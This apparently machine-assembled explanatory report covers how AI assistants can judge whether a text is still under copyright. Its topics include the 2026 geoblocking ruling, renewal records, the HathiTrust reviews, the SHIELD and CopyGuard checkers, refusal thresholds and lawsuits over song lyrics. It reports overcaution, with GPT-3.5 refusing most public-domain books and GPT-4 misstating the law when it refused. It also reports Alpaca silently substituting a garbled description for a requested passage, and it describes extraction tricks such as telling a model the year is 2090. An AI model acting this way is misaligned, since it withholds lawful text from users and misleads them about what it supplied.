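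On 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Anne Frank Fonds v Anne Frank Stichting* that anyone who puts a work online knowing that it is protected by copyright in one member state but not in others must use an effective technical measure to block access from the first state. A state-of-the-art geoblock is enough, even though some users can get around it with a VPN. If the block is not effective, the publisher of the site is responsible, not the VPN company.

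The judges' reasoning bears on the strictest-law approach. They said that treating every block as useless because VPNs can bypass it would impair free access in countries where the work is out of copyright and give the Dutch copyright "excessive territorial scope". The court thought requiring logins or subscriptions would probably also go too far, since it would deprive Belgians of free access to a text that is out of copyright there.

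The court did not consider the button an effective measure, because a visitor's own statement about location depends entirely on the visitor's honesty. *CJEU rules on geo-blocking and VPN use in Anne Frank copyright case* (2026), by De Brauw, the law firm that represented the Foundation and its partners, warns publishers that such a statement will never be enough by itself.

The national court decides the dispute itself, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Copyright in the European Union and geo-blocking* (2026). The Dutch courts therefore still have to establish whether this particular block is state of the art.

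The judgment was about a website that showed every visitor the same text, while an assistant writes a separate answer for each user, so a court could treat the two differently. But a company would be unwise to rely on that difference, because an assistant that will give the same protected poem to anyone who asks is in practice making it available to a large public.

### Choosing a law for an assistant

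Applying **the company's own law** is the easiest choice for an American company. The engineers need only one set of rules, and the model probably knows American copyright law better than any other country's. Claude's 1929 exception works this way in practice. Read literally, it would have Claude supply both *The Waste Land* and Frost's poem in Berlin, where both are protected. The Frankfurt judgment is a direct warning against this approach, which also fails users in countries with shorter terms.

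One option is to apply the strictest law everywhere, so that the assistant supplies a text only when it is in the public domain in every country. The company then doesn't need to know where the user is, and using a VPN doesn't change the answer. This is a reasonable choice for a text that will reach readers worldwide, such as a page that a user plans to publish online.

As a general rule, though, applying the longest term causes much overrefusal. Even if the assistant considered only the countries in the table, it would have to withhold *The Little Prince* until 2039 and *1984* until 2045. Canadians have been free to copy the first since 1995 and the second since 2001, so they would face 44 years of unnecessary refusals for each book. Because of a treaty about German law, Americans would have to wait until 2034 for a Frost poem that has been out of copyright in the United States since 2019.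 Wolters Kluwer makes the same objection about websites, arguing that the longest national term could become the practical standard for the whole EU.

Following the strictest law is also harder than it sounds, because an assistant has to know the term in every country, including special cases such as the one for authors who died for France. A company that wanted simplicity would probably use a rough substitute, such as refusing anything by an author who died in the last 100 years.

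**Applying the law where the user is** fits the two court decisions best. A user in Canada would get the Canadian answer, and an American on holiday in Berlin would get the German one, which may annoy the American but is legally correct. Under the EU ruling, a company that uses good location data need not worry about every user with a VPN.

A model has no access to a user's internet address, so the AI company would have to pass on the user's country. When a developer builds a product through an API, the AI company may see only the developer's server, so the developer would have to supply the country. The user's language is poor evidence of location. A request in German could come from Vienna, Zurich or a college in Ohio, and one in Spanish could come from Mexico, with a 100-year term, or Spain, with an 80-year term.

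The user's location may not be enough either, because the company might make a copy in another country. Suppose a user in London asks for a chapter of *1984*, and a server in Virginia generates the text. The company may then have copied the novel in the United States, where it is still protected. The Anne Frank judgment doesn't resolve this, since it concerned a site whose owner was in a country where the manuscripts were out of copyright. A cautious company would require the text to be out of copyright in both places or answer British users from servers in Britain.

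**Asking the user.** A question such as "Which country are you in?" is easy to ask and can bring out facts that an internet address can't show. For example, a translator in Toronto may be preparing a book for sale in France, in which case French law matters too. But a user who wants a protected text can name a country where it isn't protected. After the Anne Frank judgment, a company can't treat the user's answer as a substitute for location data in the EU.

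Asking every time would also be tiresome and usually pointless, since a Dickens novel is out of copyright everywhere and a 2025 bestseller is protected almost everywhere. The question is useful only when the answer could change what the assistant may supply, as with the three works in the table.

The best default is therefore the law of the user's country, together with the law of the place where the company makes the copy. If the assistant doesn't know the user's country, it should ask only if the text's status would differ among the likely countries. If the user's answer conflicts with reliable location data, the company should follow the data. The assistant should name the country whose law it applies when it describes a text's status.

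## Finding the facts that decide the status

Finding the facts that determine a copyright term is harder for an assistant than calculating the term, which is mostly arithmetic. Encyclopedias give a famous author's year of death, but the status of a 1950 novel may depend on a single entry in a register that few people read.

### What a model is likely to remember

| Fact | What depends on it | Can a model recall it? | Where to check |
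|---|---|---|---|
| Year the author died | The term in most countries | Usually for famous authors, often not for obscure ones | Library records of authors |
| Year and country of first publication | The 95-year US term and the home country | Usually for famous books, less often for magazine stories | Library catalogues, the first edition |
| Translator or editor | Whose dates to use | Sometimes, but it may confuse versions | The title page of the exact edition |
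| Copyright notice | US status of many works from 1931 to February 1989 | Almost never | A scan of the first edition |
| Renewal | US status of many works from 1931 to 1963 | Rarely | Renewal records |
| US publication within 30 days of foreign publication | Whether Congress could restore a foreign work's copyright | Rarely | Catalogues and reviews from the time |

Models generally recall a fact better when it appears often in their training data. Thousands of web pages give the year of Hemingway's death, while the copyright renewal of a forgotten novel may appear in only one list.

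Renewal status is especially hard to remember because the deciding fact is often that nobody filed a renewal, and no register lists missing renewals. *Plague Ship* is in the public domain because nobody renewed its copyright, but confirming this requires searching the complete records and finding no renewal. An assistant that says from memory that a book's copyright was never renewed is either repeating the result of someone else's search or guessing.

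### Where the renewal records are

The main source for older renewals is the Catalog of Copyright Entries, which the U.S. Copyright Office printed until 1977, when its records became electronic. The New York Public Library's *U.S. Copyright History 1923–1964* (2019) describes it as many dozens of thick volumes covering books, music, films, artworks and product labels. Owners renewed about 28 years after publication, so the printed volumes list renewals for books published up to about 1949, and the electronic records list renewals for later books.

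Anyone can search Stanford University's database of copyright renewals for books published from 1923 to 1963. It covers only books, so finding nothing there doesn't show that a magazine story lost its copyright.

To find all the books whose owners did not renew the copyright, a researcher also needs a list of the books originally registered. The New York Public Library began a pilot project in 2018 to extract this information from the Catalog, according to *NYPL's Sean Redmond on "Historical Copyright Records and Transparency"* (Price, 2019). *Librarians Are Finding Thousands Of Books No Longer Protected By Copyright Law* (infoDOCKET, 2023) reports that an initial overview suggested 65% to 75% of rights holders had not renewed their copyrights.

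A 1960 Copyright Office study found a much lower renewal rate of 7%, but that rate covered a whole registration category, including pamphlets and other material that owners seldom renewed. A later count of only the books registered in the same year found that owners had renewed 26% to 33%, which fits the library's estimate. The 7% figure is therefore poor evidence that 93% of books from the period are out of copyright, though people often cite it for that.

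If the only known facts are that a book is American and came out between 1931 and 1963, an assistant could start with a probability of about 70% that it is in the public domain, or lower for a bestseller.

### How HathiTrust reviews books

HathiTrust is a digital library that a group of university libraries founded in 2008. Staff at its member libraries check the copyright status of individual books. By June 2022 they had reviewed more than a million items and found over 570,000 to be in the public domain, according to HathiTrust's *Crown Copyright Project Concludes with 69K Reviews*. The work took more than 83,000 staff hours, or roughly five minutes per item.

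*Finding the Public Domain* (Levine, 2016) describes how two reviewers independently check each book. Each reviewer confirms that the scan matches its catalogue record, reads the opening pages, looks up the date of publication or of the author's death, and judges the book's copyright status. They use Stanford's database for copyright renewals and VIAF, an international file of library records about authors, for nationalities and death dates. If the reviewers disagree about the status, an expert decides.

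By February 2016, the reviews had produced these results:

| Where the book came out | Books reviewed | Public domain | Protected | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 330,369 | 53.6% | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| United Kingdom, Canada and Australia | 180,988 | 79.3% | 9.9% | 10.7% |

Among the American books whose status the reviewers could decide, about 76% were in the public domain. That is close to the share expected from the renewal estimates, although the undecided books may well be different.

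The project planned to leave difficult books undecided, because reviewers could settle many easier ones in the same time. Some of the undecided books contained photographs or other inserted material that might have a separate copyright. The reviewers also left out translations, magazines and anthologies. Their results therefore don't show how often careful people can determine the copyright status of a modern translation of Homer or a story in a 1950 magazine.

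The project's toolkit, also called *Finding the Public Domain* (Adler, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2016), describes how the team tried to limit mistakes. New reviewers had to complete at least 100 practice reviews with more than 92% accuracy. For foreign books, a program did the date arithmetic so that reviewers wouldn't add 70 to the year of the author's death and forget that the public domain begins a year later. An AI company could use the same arrangement, with the model collecting the facts and ordinary code calculating the term.

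If one reviewer judged a book protected and the other couldn't decide, the system recorded it as undetermined without consulting an expert, because HathiTrust would keep the book closed either way.

If two reviewers are each wrong about 8% of books and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 0.6% of them. In practice their mistakes are partly related, because they search the same databases and follow the same instructions. The problem is worse for an assistant that asks the same model twice. Both answers draw on the same memory, so their agreement is little extra evidence that they are right.

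### What Harvard will not guarantee

Other projects rely on HathiTrust's results. *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, August 2026) describes a new version of a collection of nearly a million digitised volumes from Harvard Library. The new version includes only volumes that HathiTrust labels as in the public domain, in the public domain in the United States, or released under CC-Zero, which owners use to give up their rights.

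Even so, they do not guarantee that the copyright information is complete or accurate. They warn that some volumes may be free of copyright in the United States but protected elsewhere, a risk they call "relatively low", and that the absence of a copyright claim doesn't prove that a work is unprotected. Users have to make their own legal assessments, and rights holders can ask for a review of any volume they think was included by mistake.

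A disclaimer like this partly reflects legal caution, so it isn't evidence that many of the labels are wrong. But it suggests that an assistant should make specific claims a user can check, such as "HathiTrust lists this edition as public domain in the United States," rather than say "This book is copyright-free," which is broader than anything the Harvard team was willing to promise.

### How SHIELD and CopyGuard check a text

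SHIELD, the 2024 system by Liu and colleagues, looks up a work's status before a model answers a request for its text. It works in four steps:

1. A detector compares the request, and in some settings the model's draft answer, with a collection of protected texts. It flags a work after five matches in a row, each based on a sequence of ten tokens. It also uses the work's title and author.
2. A status checker looks for the work on Project Gutenberg. If it is there, the system treats it as public domain.
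3. If it isn't, the system gives the title and author to a language model from Perplexity that can search the web, and asks for the copyright status.
4. The system saves the answer for future requests and tells the assistant's model whether to refuse.

A work that is missing from the detector's collection never reaches the status checker, so the company would have to keep adding new books.

Liu and colleagues chose web search because they knew of no public database with the status of every text. The Copyright Office's catalogue lists registrations and doesn't clearly separate original works from later editions. Open Library has structured data about books but not their copyright status. Project Gutenberg has only some of the texts that are free of copyright.

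CopyGuard, which *Bridging the Copyright Gap* introduced in December 2025, checks text that a user supplies as an image. It converts the image to text and searches for a copyright notice. If it finds one, it treats the content as protected without checking further. Otherwise, it searches Google to identify the source and uses a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 with web access to determine the copyright status.

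For a book, CopyGuard's question includes the title and an excerpt. The model must return 1 for "in copyright" or 0 for "public domain", along with an expiry date if there is one, the relevant law and a source for that law. Asking for a legal source improves on SHIELD's question because someone can check the source. But a model can state the law correctly and still have the wrong facts about the book.

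Both questions also contain a sample answer, which could influence the result. SHIELD's sample describes a work in the public domain, while CopyGuard's sample for books describes one under copyright. A blank template, or one example of each, would be safer.

### What a yes or no leaves out

Neither system's question includes the country, the edition or the translator. The French text of *The Little Prince* by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry, for example, is in the public domain in Germany but still protected in France, and the English translation has its own copyright term. If an assistant asks for the book's status by title and author alone, no single 1 or 0 is correct for every country and version, nor is any single expiry date.

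A system that saves its answers can repeat a mistake. If a user in Berlin asks about a book and the system saves "public domain" under its title, it may later give a user in Paris the same answer, even if the book is still protected in France. HathiTrust also reuses its decisions, but only for copies with the same catalogue record, and with further limits for multi-volume works.

Both papers acknowledge that saved answers also become outdated. SHIELD can give each answer a time limit, but with a 30-day limit, for example, it would repeat many pointless searches, and an answer saved in late December could still be wrong for most of January. Most copyright terms end on 31 December, so a better system would recalculate each work's status every 1 January.

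HathiTrust keeps the facts behind its copyright decisions so that it can update them. In 2024 its reviewers opened access to 27,000 items, found another 5,700 still protected, and recorded when those copyrights expire, according to HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* (2025). Each January it reprocesses its old reviews and opens books whose terms have ended. An assistant that saved the author's death date, the renewal and the edition could do the same. It could also calculate the status in another country without repeating the search.

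### How lookups go wrong

False copyright notices are common on old texts. A publisher may print "All rights reserved" in a reprint of a Victorian novel without adding anything copyright could protect. US law sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly using a false notice with fraudulent intent, but prosecutions are rare.

An assistant should compare the name and year in a copyright notice with the author and date of the requested passage. A notice with a professor's name and the year 2003 can't cover words that Dickens published in 1859. CopyGuard doesn't make this comparison, so it would treat a page of Dickens as protected if the scan included that notice.

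CopyGuard's rule can also fail when a notice is genuine. The MIT License, a widely used open-source licence, begins with a copyright notice and then gives anyone permission to copy the software. CopyGuard checks the licence of code documentation only if it hasn't already found a notice. Because "Copyright" is one of its search terms, it might also classify a Copyright Office circular as protected, although official federal work is in the public domain.

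Pirated copies cause the opposite mistake. Someone who uploads a recent novel may label it "public domain", and a search tool may then repeat the label. An assistant should give much more weight to a library that researched the book's status than to a site where any user can choose the label.

A lawful copy can also mislead an assistant. Project Gutenberg Australia, which is separate from the American charity, offers *1984* because the novel is in the public domain in Australia. An assistant that found it there for an American user could wrongly conclude that the book is out of copyright in the United States. SHIELD's shortcut has a similar weakness, because the American Project Gutenberg checks only US law.

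Lookups can also find the right work but the wrong edition. A search for "the *Odyssey* by Homer" on Project Gutenberg finds Butler's translation. If the user has pasted in a page of Wilson's translation, SHIELD could treat it as public domain because the title and author match. A recent registration for a new edition of Dickens could lead a checker to treat Dickens's own text as protected, even if the registration covers only a new introduction.

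Searching the web also brings up old advice. Liu and colleagues' own 2024 guide to copyright terms lists works published before 1924 as free of copyright in the United States, although by then the cutoff had moved to 1929. They took the date from an older guide, and a model that searches the web can easily do the same.

An ordinary web search can't find a renewal record that exists only as a scan. Even after the scan is converted to text, one misread letter in an author's name can hide the entry. A missed renewal makes a protected book appear to be in the public domain, so these errors lead to underrefusal. A careful researcher should therefore search for the title, the author and the person who renewed the copyright, and then check the page image.

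Language models may be more useful for finding these facts than for judging from memory whether a text is protected. They can read a scanned page, recognise different spellings of a name and compare a renewal with the original registration. Today's models can also run a long series of searches, so a company no longer has to rely on a single search query, as SHIELD and CopyGuard mostly do.

### One book from title to answer

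Suppose a user asks for the first ten pages of *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistant could settle the novella's status with these queries:

| Query | Where to look | Result | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote these pages? | Title page | Ernest Hemingway, in English | There is only one contributor to check |
| When and where did the text first appear? | Library catalogues and magazine indexes | In *Life* magazine on 1 September 1952, and as a book in New York a week later | It needed a renewal, and restoration for foreign works doesn't apply |
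| Did it have a copyright notice? | Scan of the 1952 book | Yes, with Hemingway's name | It did not lose protection for lack of a notice |
| Did anyone renew it as a book? | Book renewals for 1980 | None found | Nothing yet, because a magazine printed it first |
| Did anyone renew it as a magazine contribution? | Periodical renewals for 1980 | Yes, Hemingway's widow did | It is protected in the United States until the end of 2047 |
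| When did Hemingway die? | VIAF | 1961 | It has been free in Canada since 2012 and is protected in Britain until the end of 2031 |
| Where is the user? | Location data from the company | For example, Toronto | The Canadian answer applies, along with the law of the place where the company makes the copy |

HathiTrust's own reviewers initially got the fourth query wrong. According to Library Journal's *Steering an Elephant*, at least two people reviewed the novella and concluded that nobody had renewed its copyright and that it was therefore in the public domain. A second level of review found the renewal in a different category of the Copyright Office's records.

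Under the toolkit's rules, when two reviewers agree, an expert checks their judgement only if both are new. So HathiTrust could open access to a protected book if two experienced reviewers miss the same renewal.

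## Choosing a response when the status is uncertain

HathiTrust's reviewers could leave a difficult book undecided, but an assistant has to respond to the user. When it can't tell whether copyright protects a text, it has to weigh the risk of supplying a protected text against the risk of withholding one in the public domain.

### When the risk is low enough

Let *p* be the probability that the text is protected, *W* the cost of wrongly reproducing it and *R* the cost of wrongly refusing. Each choice then has an average cost:

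- Reproducing the text: *p* × *W*
- Refusing: (1 − *p*) × *R*

Reproducing is the better choice when *p* × *W* is less than (1 − *p*) × *R*. Adding *p* × *R* to both sides and dividing by *R* + *W* gives the rule:

**Reproduce the text when *p* < *R* / (*R* + *W*).**

If *W* is 20 and *R* is 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. Only the ratio between the two costs matters:

| *W* divided by *R* | Reproduce if *p* is below |
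|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

Nobody has measured these costs, so the 20 is only illustrative. It would be right, for example, if a needless refusal wasted half a minute of the user's time, worth about 15 cents, and one in 10,000 wrongly supplied texts led to a $30,000 court award. The average legal cost of a wrongly supplied text would then be $3, which is 20 times 15 cents. With an award of $150,000, the ratio would be 100. Counting the copyright owner's lost sales would raise it further.

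An instruction to decline whenever unsure, like the one in the Fable 5.1 prompt, in effect sets the threshold close to zero. That makes sense only if needless refusals do almost no harm. The rule also works only if *p* is calibrated. An assistant that puts the risk at 2% when it is really 25% will supply many protected texts while appearing to follow the rule.

### What a lookup is worth

Suppose a user asks for the first chapter of an American novel from 1955, and the assistant doesn't know whether the book's copyright was renewed. Let *p* be 0.25, an illustrative figure close to the share of protected books among those whose status HathiTrust could determine. The expected loss is 0.25 × 20 = 5 from supplying the chapter and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from refusing. The assistant should refuse if it has to answer immediately, even though the book is probably in the public domain.

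A perfect lookup would prevent both errors, so it is worth up to 0.75 times as much as avoiding one needless refusal. If the company saves the result and 100 people ask for the same chapter, the lookup is worth up to 75 times as much as avoiding one.

A lookup is worth the most, about 0.95, when *p* is exactly at the threshold, and much less when the answer is already clear. A perfect lookup is worth only 0.002 for a Dickens novel with a *p* of 0.0001, and 0.001 for a 2025 bestseller with a *p* of 0.999.

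Real searches miss some renewals. Imagine 1,000 novels like the one from 1955, of which 250 are protected because someone renewed them:

- If the search misses 10% of the renewals, it finds nothing for 775 novels, and 25 of those are protected. The risk for each is 3.2%, so the assistant can supply them.
- If it misses 20%, it finds nothing for 800 novels, and 50 of those are protected. The risk is 6.3%, so the assistant should still refuse.

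With these costs, a search that misses more than 15% of renewals is useless because it never changes the decision. An assistant that searches book renewals but not magazine renewals could easily miss that many for authors who published in both.

### Short quotations

If the user wants only two sentences of the 1955 novel for a review, *W* is much lower, because two sentences can't replace the book and the law often allows such a quotation. If *W* falls to 0.5 and *R* stays at 1, the threshold rises to 67%, and the assistant should supply the sentences without looking anything up.

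*R* may fall as well, since losing two sentences matters less than losing a chapter. But even if *R* were only 0.2, the threshold would be 29%, still above the 25% risk. The formula also understates the case for quoting, because it doesn't count refusing a lawful quotation from a protected book as a mistake.

A two-line quotation is a tiny share of a novel but may be half of a short poem. The assistant should also keep a running total, so that it can allow the first quotation but still stop a user who is collecting a chapter piece by piece. If each two-sentence quotation has a *W* of 0.5, forty of them in a row have a combined *W* of 20, the same as the chapter.

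### Between the full text and a refusal

When the full text is too risky, the assistant can often still give the user much of what they need:

| Response | When it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A short quotation | The user is discussing the text | It doesn't help someone who needs the whole passage |
| A summary | The user wants to know what happens or what the author argues | A long, detailed retelling of a novel can infringe |
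| A free older translation | The user asked for a modern version of an old foreign work | The wording differs from the version requested |
| A pointer to a lawful copy | A library, publisher or licensed website has the text | The user may have to pay or wait |
| A question about the country or edition | The answer could change what the assistant may supply | It delays the user |

The assistant can combine these options, for example by summarising the 1955 chapter, quoting a sentence and naming a library catalogue that lists the book. If the summary and the catalogue reference reduce the harm of a needless refusal from 1 to 0.4, the average harm falls from 0.75 to 0.30.

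Some models already offered alternatives to quoting in 2024. When GPT-4 refused to quote *You Can Heal Your Life*, it offered a summary and a discussion of the book's themes. Mueller and colleagues also asked Alpaca, an early chatbot, for an original passage from *Charlotte's Web*. Alpaca instead described Charlotte writing "humble" in her web to convince the farmer that Wilbur is special. This avoided copying, but Alpaca didn't say that it was giving a description instead of the passage. It also confused the plot, since Charlotte first impresses the farmer with "Some Pig" and writes "humble" last.

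An older translation can be a close substitute for a newer one. If a user asks for the first chapter of *Anna Karenina* in Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky's 2000 translation, the assistant can offer Constance Garnett's 1901 version instead. It should name Garnett, because a student whose class is discussing the newer wording needs to know that this is a different text.

Changing a few words of a protected passage is not a safe compromise. According to Mueller and colleagues, German courts still treat an altered text as a reproduction if it keeps the original's distinctive character and makes the same overall impression. The user would also get an inaccurate text.

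### How far to trust a user's claim

Users sometimes say that they wrote a text or have permission to copy it. How much this claim should change the assistant's estimate depends on how likely it was to be true beforehand and how often people would make it falsely.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the full lyrics of a current hit, and one of them is the songwriter and says so. If 5% of the others falsely claim to be the songwriter, there are about 50 false claims for the one true claim. The assistant should therefore be about 98% sure that a person who claims to be the songwriter has no rights in the song.

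The same claim deserves much more weight when someone pastes in an unfamiliar short story and asks for corrections. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such users wrote the story or have permission to copy it, and half of the other 100 would lie about it. A claim of authorship is then true about 95% of the time. *W* is also low, because the user already has the text and the assistant only returns it with changes.

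An assistant should check a user's claims when it can. For example, if a user says that a poet died in 1940, looking up the date takes seconds. A photograph of a title page is better evidence than a typed date, though someone could fake it.

Other claims may be true without settling the question. Buying a paperback doesn't give the buyer the right to copy it, although a copy made for someone who already owns the book is less likely to replace a sale. Going out of print doesn't end a book's copyright either, but it makes lost sales less likely and a lawful copy harder to find, so it lowers *W* and raises *R*.

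A developer's statement about copyright in a system prompt usually deserves more weight than an anonymous user's. If a publisher builds a tool for searching its own books and states that it owns the rights, the AI company knows who made the claim and has a contract with the publisher. The model should apply the claim only to that publisher's books.

In the United States, someone can infringe copyright without intending to. An AI company that believed a false claim about the rights to a text could therefore still be liable if a court decided that the company had made the copy.

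### The case for blunt rules

A company can avoid most of these judgements by forbidding long extracts or lyrics altogether. Such a rule doesn't depend on what users say, so they gain nothing by lying. Without it, if users discover that an assistant supplies any poem they date to 1925, people who want protected poems will start giving that date, and an estimate of *p* based on earlier, mostly honest requests will be too low.

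Blunt rules are also predictable. An assistant that estimates *p* each time might supply a text when its estimate is 4% and refuse it an hour later when its estimate is 6%. Users would find this arbitrary, and the company's lawyers would struggle to predict what the assistant will do.

In the United States, a court can award damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone infringed wilfully, and ordinarily up to $30,000 if the infringement wasn't wilful. Supplying one song to a thousand users doesn't raise the limit, but a mistaken rule can affect thousands of works at once. A documented search for a renewal could help a company show that a mistake wasn't wilful, which is another reason to keep the results of lookups.

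### The lawsuits over assistants' answers

Several recent lawsuits over assistants' answers concern song lyrics, which are short enough for an assistant to reproduce in full.

| Case | What the owners allege about the answers | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Munich) | ChatGPT reproduced German lyrics in response to simple requests | Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025; appeal pending |
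| *Concord v. Anthropic*, first suit (California, 2023) | Claude reproduced lyrics from 499 songs, distorted them and wrote substitutes | Hearings in October 2026; no ruling reported |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, second suit (California, January 2026) | Claude's answers infringe, in a suit over 20,517 works | Judge dismissed claims in November 2026 but let the publishers try again |
| *BMG v. Anthropic* (California, 2026) | Claude reproduced lyrics, with six examples | Hearing set for 24 February 2027 |
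| Sony and Warner Chappell v. Anthropic (California, August 2026) | Claude can reproduce protected lyrics | Complaint filed; no ruling reported |

**GEMA v. OpenAI.** GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that its models had learned statistical patterns and did not store the lyrics, and that users were responsible for any infringing answers. The court disagreed and held that memorising the lyrics in the model and delivering them to a user were both acts of reproduction (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

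Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts produced the lyrics and because OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed the models. Under that reasoning, the result might be different when a user lies or goes to great lengths to obtain a text.

Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA won an injunction, damages and the right to information from OpenAI. The court rejected a separate claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the injunction also bars OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, and an appeal is pending.

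The same court has since ruled against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again found infringement in both the model and its outputs.

In the first Concord suit, Universal, Concord and ABKCO want the judge to rule that Anthropic infringed their lyrics both in training and in Claude's answers. They also argue that AI-written lyrics are flooding streaming services and diluting the market for human songwriters, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), a summary from a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies.

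Anthropic argues that training on lyrics is fair use and that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Anthropic also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the disputed answers. Who made the copy is especially important because, according to Anthropic, the publishers have dropped their claims that it was indirectly liable for other people's infringement.

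The publishers argue that Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics show that Anthropic controls what Claude produces (PayAuthors, *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic replies that the guardrails show it didn't train Claude in order to reproduce lyrics, and cites expert analysis that the current ones are "extremely effective" (PayAuthors, *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text*, 2026). If the publishers' argument succeeds, a company's safeguards could count against it. Removing them would still be a poor defence, because the assistant would then supply more protected text.

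Infringing answers could also weaken a company's defence of its training. In two earlier cases, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, courts accepted that training on books was fair use. The publishers argue that their case is different because nobody had shown infringing answers in those two. If the judge agrees, one reproduced song could cost a company far more than the damages for that song, and *W* would be much higher than 20.

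The judge has given mixed signals about Anthropic's fair use defence, though remarks at a hearing are weak evidence of how she will rule. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that on 21 October 2026 she appeared open to the defence and said that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify. Nine days later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output at issue.

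In the second Concord suit, Anthropic objected that the complaint gave no example of Claude reproducing any of the 20,517 works, according to PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that on 4 November the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. Anthropic had not asked the judge to dismiss the claim that it downloaded pirated copies, so that claim probably survives.

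Anthropic makes a similar objection in the BMG case. It says all six of BMG's examples come from a 2023 investigation for the first Concord suit (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim*, 2026). Anthropic therefore wants the judge to dismiss the claim about answers from later models.

The lack of recent examples suggests that Claude now reproduces fewer lyrics. Strict rules may be the reason, so the lack of examples doesn't show that looser rules would be safe.

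Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed a complaint against Anthropic in August 2026 that covers at least "thousands if not tens of thousands" of works. Hong (2026) reports in *Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* that the publishers want up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed song, so the total could reach billions of dollars. Anthropic replied that the suit recycles allegations from earlier cases. The complaint covers piracy, scraping and training as well as Claude's answers, so an award wouldn't show how much was due to the answers alone.

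The lawsuits are a strong reason to refuse to supply the full lyrics of recent songs. Those lyrics are almost certainly protected, a complete copy can replace the original, and a user can usually find them on a licensed website in seconds. The lawsuits are much less relevant to a Victorian novel or an American book whose copyright was not renewed.

### What blunt rules cost

The main drawback of refusing is that users lose access to works in the public domain. Suppose a company refuses all requests for long extracts from American books published between 1931 and 1963. If a quarter of the requested books are protected, three out of four refusals withhold a text that Americans may freely copy.

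The loss is greatest for books that are hard to find. An obscure 1955 novel may be available only in a few libraries and may have no sales left to protect. If *W* were 5 and *R* were 3 for such a book, the threshold would be 0.375, and the assistant could supply a chapter at a *p* of 0.25. A company worried about statutory damages might still choose a higher *W*, because an owner can claim them without proving lost sales.

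A company can reduce this problem without estimating a probability for every request. It could keep a strict rule for recent lyrics, supply texts that are certainly free to copy, and require a lookup of the copyright status of uncertain ones. The lookup would delay some answers, but the company wouldn't have to rely on the user's word or the model's memory.

Blunt rules can also encourage false statements about the law. According to PayAuthors, the publishers quote Amodei as saying that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content" because it is illegal. That rule is simple as a company policy, but a model that learned it as law could repeat GPT-4's mistake of treating copyright as a ban on all quotation.

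### Giving the real reason for a refusal

A company can have a strict rule without letting its assistant misstate the law. "I can't reproduce book passages in this app" may be true of *A Tale of Two Cities*, but "I can't reproduce this because it's copyrighted" is false, since the novel is in the public domain. Someone who believes the second statement might drop the novel from a course or pay for permission they don't need.

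The explanation should match the actual reason:

| Why the assistant declines | What it could tell the user |
|---|---|
| The text is protected and no exception seems to apply | "This book is under copyright in the United States until the end of 2047. I can summarise the chapter or quote a sentence or two." |
| The status is uncertain | "I couldn't establish whether anyone renewed this book's copyright, so I don't know whether it's still protected." |
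| A company rule forbids it | "I'm not allowed to reproduce long passages here. This text is in the public domain in the United States, so you can copy it from another source." |
| The model can't recall the text | "I don't remember this passage accurately enough to reproduce it." |

The honest explanation in the third row creates almost no legal risk for the company, since the text is free and the assistant still doesn't supply it. It may annoy the user, who can see that the company is being stricter than the law, but it also lets them look for the text elsewhere.

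Sometimes a model declines because of a pattern learned in training and can't identify that as the reason. Its response can still keep the refusal separate from the text's legal status, for example by stating that a novel is in the public domain but that the model can't provide the passage. When an output filter blocks an answer, the app should tell the user only that the wording matched an existing text.

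## Testing whether a model judges status correctly

A test that uses only protected books can't show whether a model copies little because it respects copyright or because it hasn't memorised the books. As a control, researchers therefore need to make the same requests for texts in the public domain. If a model copies those at length but hardly copies the protected ones, it is probably treating the two groups differently. The test reveals little if the model copies neither.

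### Copying from 40 famous books

In 2024, Mueller and colleagues used this control to test seven chat models on 20 protected and 20 public domain books. They wrote 29 types of request designed to get as much text as possible from the models. Some simply asked for text, such as the full first chapter, while others used tricks, such as telling the model to pretend that the year is 2090. A program then counted the characters in every passage longer than 160 characters that matched the book, allowing for isolated one-word differences.

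They measured how selectively each model copied by dividing the amount copied per protected book by the amount copied per public domain book. They call this measure specificity, and a lower ratio is better. They also labelled a sample of answers by hand. The refusals in the table include those where the model gave no reason or a reason other than copyright.

| Model | Characters copied per protected book | Characters copied per public domain book | Ratio | Protected: refused | Public domain: refused |
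|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 | 0.023 | 73.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5 | 2,716.0 | 0.023 | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 697.2 | 1,898.7 | 0.367 | 44.1% | 11.5% |
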